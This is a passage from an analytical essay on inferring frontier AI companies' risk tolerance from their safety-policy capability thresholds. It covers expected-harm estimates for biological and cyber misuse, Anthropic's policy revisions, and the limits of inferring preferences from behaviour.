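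These figures depend heavily on how many people would want to attack. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10 per cent, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to attack rises, to one person in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A company that measures laboratory uplift carefully but assumes no new attackers will appear could seriously underestimate the risk.

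Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to review the estimates. Their median estimate was somewhat lower, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Taken separately, the specialists expected a rise from 5,000 to 7,000. Reading Righetti's own figures in a draft may have moved the reviewers' answers towards those figures, but some of their ranges still didn't overlap.

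A larger survey avoided this problem because its participants didn't see Righetti's estimates. Williams and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the specialists had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The participants considered several possible AI capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

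| Estimate | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, lone attackers | 0.15% | 1.05% | 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers, lone attackers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Righetti, if AI also helps find new viruses | 0.15% | 1.3% | 50,000 |
| Williams and colleagues, any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | At least 1,200 |
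| Parry and colleagues, any human-caused outbreak in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.7% | About 400, if each outbreak kills 100,000 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from multiplying the increase in probability by 100,000 deaths. The estimates differ by a factor of 125, which is much better than a factor of a million. But the estimates concern different capabilities and different epidemics, so an outsider can't safely combine, say, the probability from one row with the death toll from another.

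Even within one study, multiplying the estimates doesn't always give the reported result. Righetti puts the potential deaths from an epidemic at 2.5 million, and 1.05 per cent of that is about 26,000, not the reported 14,000. The lower figure is the median of many simulations with lopsided distributions, whereas an average gives more weight to rare, enormous epidemics. Two companies could therefore read the same study and set different thresholds because one planned for the median and the other for the average.

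If a company accepted Righetti's central estimates and placed its threshold exactly at this scenario, it would be tolerating almost 12,000 extra deaths a year from models just below the threshold. It's hard to believe that any of the four developers would knowingly do that. An outsider who gets a result this high should suspect that the company expects fewer attackers or acts well before the capability appears.

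Righetti concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because OpenAI's definition is based on the size of a harm, while Righetti's figure of 12,000 is a yearly average over many possible outcomes. Every epidemic in the model kills at least 10,000 people, so it would count as severe even without AI.

The survey by Williams and colleagues also gives a rough value for *m*, the share of risk that safeguards remove. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that specialists lowered their forecasts almost to the baseline when they assumed a package of protections. If "almost to the baseline" means 0.4 per cent, the protections remove 1.1 of the 1.2 added percentage points, or about 92 per cent. But an AI company can't impose one of those protections, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic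 DNA and other genetic material, so its own safeguards would presumably remove less.

### Expected losses from cyberattacks

The formula for cyberattacks is similar, but harm is usually better measured in dollars than in deaths. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

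AI can increase all four factors. If it raised each by 50 per cent, expected losses would be about 5.1 times the baseline (1.5⁴). An outsider who counted only the higher chance of success would estimate the added risk at half the baseline, when it would be about four times the baseline. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor consistently accounted for most of the increase, so this could be a common mistake.

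They linked the four factors to scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, and a language model simulated experts for all nine scenarios. In these estimates, the best models of autumn 2025 increased expected losses in seven scenarios, and models that could solve every task in both tests would increase losses further. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since come close to a perfect score on Cybench, so the estimates for a perfect score are now more relevant for that test.

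The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The inferred risk tolerance therefore depends on whose estimates are used. Suppose ransomware costs smaller companies $1 billion a year without AI, and a developer sets its threshold at a certain Cybench score. If one group of experts thinks a model with that score would raise losses by 50 per cent and another thinks 500 per cent, the developer appears to tolerate either $500 million or $5 billion a year in additional losses.

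In the espionage scenario, expected losses fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder very skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. A developer whose threshold was set at that level would therefore seem to tolerate a negative amount of risk.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, and they hope that regulators will eventually set limits directly on expected harm. If developers adopted such limits, nobody would need to infer their tolerance from capability thresholds.

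### When a ranking survives

Uncertainty that ruins an estimate of one company's tolerance can matter much less when comparing two companies. Suppose company A acts at an uplift of 2 and company B at an uplift of 6. Using the ranges from the biological example, A tolerates between 0.2 and 200,000 added deaths a year, and B tolerates between 1 and 1,000,000. The ranges overlap almost completely. But if the companies hold the same beliefs about attackers and attacks, B always tolerates five times as much as A, because *n*, *p* and *D* cancel out:

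*T*(B) / *T*(A) = (6 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 5.

The ranking can be wrong if the companies' beliefs differ. If A expects 10,000 deaths per successful attack and B expects 1,000, with the other inputs as before, A tolerates 100 added deaths a year and B only 50. In general, B is the more tolerant company unless A's estimate of the baseline risk, *n* × *p* × *D*, is more than five times B's. A factor of five is easy to exceed. If A's estimates of *n*, *p* and *D* were each 71 per cent higher than B's, the two companies would tie.

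The ranking is therefore more likely to hold if the companies' beliefs agree closely. If each company's beliefs were drawn independently from the ranges in the biological example, B would be the more tolerant company about 67 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance. If the logarithms of the two companies' baseline estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the figure would be about 92 per cent. The developers read much of the same research and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so their beliefs are probably correlated, but nobody outside the companies knows how strongly.

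Both companies also have to measure uplift against the same baseline. In the earlier example of laboratory novices, changing the comparison group cut the measured uplift from 6 to 1.2. This reduces (*u* − 1) from 5 to 0.2, so the choice of comparison group alone can change the apparent tolerance 25-fold.

A ranking doesn't require exact values of *u*. For novel biological weapons, Meta's threshold is the easiest to reach and Anthropic's the hardest, with OpenAI's in between. So if the three companies share beliefs, Anthropic lets the risk without safeguards grow the most before its threshold applies, and Meta the least.

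A company with a higher threshold may tolerate less risk than one with a lower threshold, because it can apply safeguards before a model reaches that threshold. Suppose one company acts when the added risk reaches 100 deaths a year and has no safeguards before then. Another acts when the risk without safeguards reaches 500 deaths a year, but already has safeguards that remove 90 per cent of it. The second company accepts at most 50 deaths a year, half as many as the first. Anthropic and OpenAI both apply safeguards to models that have reached their lower biological thresholds, so an outsider would need to know how well those safeguards work before ranking the two companies' tolerance for risk from novel weapons.

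## Other explanations for differing thresholds, and how to test them

A threshold depends on how much risk a company will accept, but also on what the company believes about attackers, what its safeguards cost, what its staff can measure, whom it is writing for and whose document it started from. Anthropic's thresholds are the best material for telling these influences apart, because the company has revised them often and usually explains why. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the earlier versions show six main revisions.

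| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Demoted its threshold for autonomous replication | Harder to trigger safeguards | These abilities don't need the stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and split its research threshold in two | More triggers | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
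| February 2026 | Dropped the lower research threshold | Harder to reach | Part of a complete rewrite |
| April 2026 | Reworded the research threshold | Could go either way | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
| May 2026 | Reworded the novel-weapons threshold | More ability needed, but less harm | To fit the threat it had in mind |
| July 2026 | Reworded the research threshold again | Harder to reach, or the same | AI that only offsets a slowdown shouldn't count |

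### Beliefs about danger

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason to switch on ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic demoted this threshold to a "checkpoint". When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it more and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but doesn't automatically apply them. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities needed ASL-3 at the levels it first considered.

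A company can make this kind of change without accepting more risk. Suppose it tolerates a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and thinks one escaped model in 100 would cause one. It can then allow a 1-in-100 chance that its model escapes. If it comes to believe that only one escaped model in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe, it can allow a 1-in-10 chance of escape.

Anthropic's risk tolerance probably didn't change here. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, which it would have had little reason to do if it had become more relaxed about risk. But it published no estimate from before or after the change, and its changelog cites no study or incident that changed its beliefs. A real change of belief should also affect things other than the threshold, such as the company's forecasts, research spending or advice to governments.

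### Costs, safeguards and open weights

If crossing a threshold would be very burdensome, a company has a reason to set it high or to be slow to admit that a model has crossed it. Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves once the models reached the next thresholds for weapons and research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic.

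He writes that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. ASL-3 was different because Anthropic found that it could run its safeguards at a reasonable cost. This could explain why Anthropic acted on doubt alone at its lower biological threshold but not at its higher one.

The doctor's formula shows how large the effect could be. A company that considers a missed crossing 19 times as bad as adding safeguards needlessly should act when the chance of a crossing reaches 5 per cent. If the safeguards cost ten times as much and nothing else changes, including how much the company cares about the victims, the ratio falls to 1.9 and the company should wait until the chance is about 34 per cent.

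If the burden of declaring a crossing explains the differing thresholds, a company should become readier to declare crossings when that burden falls, even without new evidence of danger. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was a rough test of this. Anthropic stopped implying that it would pause if it couldn't meet the higher standards, and nine months later it told investors that it had met its research threshold. That fits the burden explanation, but Anthropic's models also improved a great deal in those nine months.

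A developer's thresholds may also depend on whether it publishes a model's weights, because it can then no longer monitor users or ban accounts. Suppose those safeguards would remove 80 per cent of the risk, and a company tolerates 50 added deaths a year. It could offer a model through its own servers until the risk without safeguards reached 250 deaths a year, but could publish the weights only if that risk was below 50. Meta's framework covers both kinds of release, so Meta may have chosen some low thresholds with open models in mind. If so, we would expect it to treat an open model more strictly than an equally capable closed one.

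### What a company can measure

In October 2024 Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety margin, a sixfold "buffer" between the models it tested and the threshold. Its actual caution may have changed very little, even though the new text looks less careful than the old one. Anthropic had already admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence.

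The change to the research thresholds in February 2026 is harder to excuse. The lower of the two was for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this also removed a commitment. Once a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

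Of the six revisions, this one looks most like a rise in tolerance, because the threshold disappeared just as models were approaching it. However, Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and the new policy added a sabotage threshold and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic therefore kept much of the analysis but gave up the promise that it would end with an acceptable level of risk.

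The next two changes concern how to measure faster progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the remaining research threshold if it could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the rate of progress, compared with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. It also added the test of whether a model could replace the company's whole research staff. In July, Anthropic added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it had seen without such help.

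The table below shows how these choices change the threshold. The cases are invented, and all rates are multiples of the 2018–2024 average.

| Expected progress without AI's help | Fastest past progress without AI's help | Rate needed, February | Rate needed, April | Rate needed, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

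The April wording could make the threshold easier or harder to reach, while the July wording could only make it harder or leave it unchanged. Anthropic also tightened another condition in July. The trend now has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could lead" to it.

Anthropic's explanation for the change, that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", fits the facts better than the suspicion that it made the threshold harder to meet because its models were getting close. In November, four months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met the harder version, which would be odd if it had changed the text to avoid crossing the threshold. There is little sign that its risk tolerance changed in either rewording, though the announcement would be stronger evidence if crossing the threshold could still force the company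 to pause.

In May, the novel-weapons threshold changed to require more help from the model but less damage from the weapon. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped an expert-backed team to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, the model has had to substitute for scarce experts, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. A model could therefore cross either version without crossing the other. For example, a model that significantly helped experts to make something ten times worse than COVID-19, but couldn't replace them, would cross only the February version.

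The text alone therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic became more tolerant. The timing raises suspicion because in June the company found it hard to place Mythos 5 below the new threshold. But its planned safeguards at that threshold are the same in both versions, so the rewording probably had little effect on the risk it took.

### Regulators and investors

OpenAI's two severity floors show that a company may define the same harm differently in its own policy and in a document it writes to satisfy the law. Anthropic's documents also differed in November 2026. The system card for Mythos 5.2 placed the model below the research threshold, but a day later Anthropic told investors in a filing that the company had met it. Zinner reports that Anthropic described the first assessment as uncertain and had warned investors in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

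The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the system card would think Anthropic was further from the threshold than someone who read only the filing would. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose this one early. When two documents from one company differ as expected given their audiences, the difference is weak evidence about the company's risk tolerance.

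### Shared templates

Similar thresholds can be as misleading as different ones, because one company may have borrowed its threshold from another. Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that two companies have similar risk tolerances. Suppose also that thresholds written independently match 60 per cent of the time when the companies' tolerances are similar and 20 per cent of the time when they aren't. A match then raises the outsider's estimate to 75 per cent. But if one company copies the other's thresholds half of the time, those match rates rise to 80 and 60 per cent, and a match raises the estimate only to 57 per cent.

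If developers copied from each other, their frameworks should share phrases and omissions, and revisions to one should follow revisions to another. Departures from a copied template are more informative than the copied parts because somebody had to decide on them. Meta's inclusion of large-scale fraud, for example, is better evidence of Meta's own thinking than the criteria it shares with OpenAI.

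### Competition and publicity

Anthropic wanted its thresholds to limit its own risk, but it also hoped that crossing one would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. A company with that aim might set a threshold where crossing it would get attention, which may not be the point where the risk becomes unacceptable.

The plan didn't work well, because Anthropic's models entered what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky feared that if one company stopped work on such evidence while others continued, it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

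Competition also gives the best argument that Anthropic's tolerance did change in 2026. According to the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Anthropic replies that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Suppose its models add 10 expected deaths a year and its rivals' models add 40. If Anthropic pauses, its contribution falls to zero, but less careful rivals take its customers and their contribution rises to 55. Continuing leads to 50 expected deaths a year, five fewer than pausing.

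Whether tolerance rose therefore depends on which risk one measures. Anthropic now accepts more risk from its own models than it once promised to, but the total risk to the world that it accepts may not have risen. The promise was also weaker than many people thought because, as Williams and Freund note, a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A company that relaxes its safeguards soon after a rival's release, with no new evidence about harm, is probably responding to competition.

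### Companies that don't agree with themselves

Anthropic may not have a single risk tolerance. Karnofsky recalls that some staff thought ASL-3 security should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others had a much lower standard in mind. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies, writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

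The way a company makes decisions can affect its threshold as much as anyone's preferences do. Suppose three executives would accept up to 10, 50 and 500 added deaths a year. If each has a veto, the company's limit is 10. If they decide by majority vote, it is 50, and if the most tolerant executive decides alone, it is 500. An outsider should suspect this explanation when a company's apparent tolerance jumps after a change of staff or approval rules, or when its decisions don't fit any single limit.

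### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Many explanations fit the same thresholds, and watching companies for longer can't identify the right one without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by splitting an agent into a *reward function*, which describes what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all its good reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

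Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever a model triples an attacker's chance of success. At least four explanations predict exactly the same decisions:

- The company wants few deaths and reasons sensibly about how to prevent them.
- It wants nothing at all and follows its rule mechanically.
- It wants only to follow the rule, and does so perfectly.
- It wants as many deaths as possible, but always chooses the opposite of what would achieve this.

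More observations don't help, because the four explanations predict the same future decisions too. Scientists often choose the simplest explanation in such cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann tested that idea by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The program for a company that wants deaths and reasons backwards is only two minus signs longer than the program for a sensible company. The programs for the two explanations in which the company just follows its rule contain little more than a description of the rule.

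Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these empty ones, because it must specify which decisions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. They support this with examples from psychology but don't prove it. A critic could reply that the sensible explanation may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Even then, the problem of the two minus signs would remain.

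People already know roughly what executives want and what mistakes they make, so they reject the explanation that OpenAI wants a pandemic and is bad at causing one. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge "normative assumptions", and they consider their result "no reason for despair" because a few such assumptions might be enough. An analyst of AI companies should therefore write the assumptions down. For example, a comparison of two companies might assume that both want fewer deaths, understood their test results and would have acted on worse ones.

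### Conclusions that need less information

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies a milder version of the problem, in which the observer assumes a particular link between wants and behaviour. Several reward functions usually still fit, but Skalse and Abate work out how many, and how wrong the assumed link can be before the conclusions fail. Similarly, if two companies act at uplifts of 2 and 6, the ranking of their risk tolerances holds unless the first company's estimate of the baseline risk is more than five times the second's.

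Laidlaw and Russell (2021) showed in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that decisions made under uncertainty are especially informative about the decision-maker's preferences. Any official would let a traveller go after a negative result from a perfectly accurate test, so that decision reveals nothing about the official. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision reveals how the official weighs public health against freedom of movement. Similarly, a company's decision about a model reveals more about its risk tolerance when it "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed a threshold than when the model is obviously harmless.

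But the method needs many decisions, and the observer must know how likely each possible mistake was. If a company's estimated chances of a crossing are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, an outsider would need to see about 70 decisions to be 95 per cent confident of finding the company's cut-off to within 5 percentage points. OpenAI made three of the six early threshold decisions in 2025 and 2026, Meta two and Anthropic one, and the companies described their doubts in words. Laidlaw and Russell also show that an observer can sometimes learn the preferences of someone who ignores useful information, but only by making assumptions about which information that person might be ignoring.

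It is more realistic to aim for bounds on a company's tolerance. If an analyst is confident that a company's estimate of the baseline lies between 20 and 500 deaths a year, and the company acts at an uplift of 3, its tolerance lies between 40 and 1,000 added deaths a year. That range is wide, but it excludes both 10 and 10,000. A second company that acted at an uplift of 1.05 would tolerate between 1 and 25. The second company would be less tolerant even if the two estimated the baseline differently, as long as both estimates were between 20 and 500.

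### Five tests

If a company looks unusually tolerant of biological risk but not of cyber risk, it probably has unusual beliefs about biology. If it looks tolerant across all three hazards, and in its legal filings as well as its own policy, general risk tolerance becomes a more plausible explanation. The three thresholds aren't independent evidence, though, because the same people may have written them all from the same template.

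**Response to the same evidence.** Differences in belief should shrink when two companies see the same convincing study, while differences in tolerance should remain. In both rows below, company A's threshold starts at an uplift of 1.1 and company B's at 2. A study then convinces both companies that the baseline is 300 deaths a year.

| Why the thresholds differed | A's new threshold | B's new threshold |
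|---|---|---|
| Beliefs: both tolerate 100 added deaths, but A expected a baseline of 1,000 and B expected 100 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Tolerance: both expected a baseline of 1,000, but A tolerates 100 added deaths and B tolerates 1,000 | 1.33 | 4.33 |

Real studies are rarely this convincing. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of biological uplift and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company did not change the wording of its known-weapons threshold from February to July 2026.

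Comparing successive versions of one company's thresholds removes many of the differences that confuse comparisons between companies. An analyst can date each change and check whether new evidence came before it, whether a model was close to the threshold, and whether the safeguards changed too. Anthropic's removal of its research threshold looks worse on these checks than its later rewordings do.

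The case of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview showed that equal capability isn't enough for a fair comparison of two companies' decisions. The models should also have appeared at about the same time, with similar customers and equally ready safeguards.

Manski (2004) explains in *Measuring Expectations* that the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists can reduce this ambiguity by asking people what they expect. An analyst could likewise ask AI companies to estimate the number of serious attackers, their chance of success with and without the model, the likely death toll, and the chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

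Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers do. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so other developers might well give the same answer. The analyst can address this objection by asking developers for two probabilities, one with the planned safeguards and one without. Because companies would have an obvious reason to give low numbers, it would help to also ask for forecasts that outsiders can check, such as the share of novices who will finish the next laboratory trial.

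### Two claims put to the tests

Anthropic may have accepted less risk from known biological weapons in 2025 than the wording of its threshold implied. This claim concerns one company at one time, so differences in belief between companies don't matter. Anthropic's documents are consistent with it. Since October 2024 the policy had required staff to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and in May 2025 Anthropic switched on ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, which also fits the claim.

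Anthropic may have acted early because the cost of the safeguards was reasonable or because it wanted good publicity. Neither explanation contradicts the claim, which is about the risk Anthropic accepted, not its motives. The size of the difference is unknown, however, because Anthropic gave no probability that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. If it thought the probability was 20 per cent, it acted as though a missed crossing would be at least four times as bad as adding safeguards needlessly.

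Meta's written threshold for novel biological weapons is easier to reach than Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that Anthropic tolerates more risk from these weapons, because the two thresholds don't mark the same kind of decision. Anthropic already runs safeguards on models below its threshold, and Meta usually responds to a High model by releasing it with mitigations.

The remaining tests don't support the claim either. Anthropic's February wording required only significant help and was closer to Meta's in that respect, so the apparent difference grew in May without clear evidence that either company's tolerance had changed. The closest thing to a comparison of similar models is Meta's own test, in which Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly the same share of dangerous biology requests. Neither company has published the probabilities that would show whether they disagree about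 the danger. The claim might still be true, but a difference between thresholds isn't enough to support it.

### A checklist for published comparisons

A reader can judge a published ranking of companies' risk tolerance by asking these questions:

1. Did the author use the current version of every document, and give its date?
2. Do the thresholds concern the same attackers, task, severity of harm and baseline?
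3. Did the author separate what each company plans to do from what it recommends to others or writes to satisfy a law?
4. Is the comparison about risk before safeguards, risk after safeguards, or risk added to what competitors already offer?
5. Did the author account for safeguards that start below the threshold, and for whether the company publishes its weights?
6. Which beliefs about attackers and death tolls did the author assume, and how different would they have to be to reverse the ranking?
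7. Did the author check the ranking against decisions about real models, including cases where the company was in doubt?
8. If the thresholds are similar, could one company have copied the other?
9. Would the ranking have been the same under each company's previous wording?
10. Did the author ask the companies for their probabilities, and report any refusal to answer?
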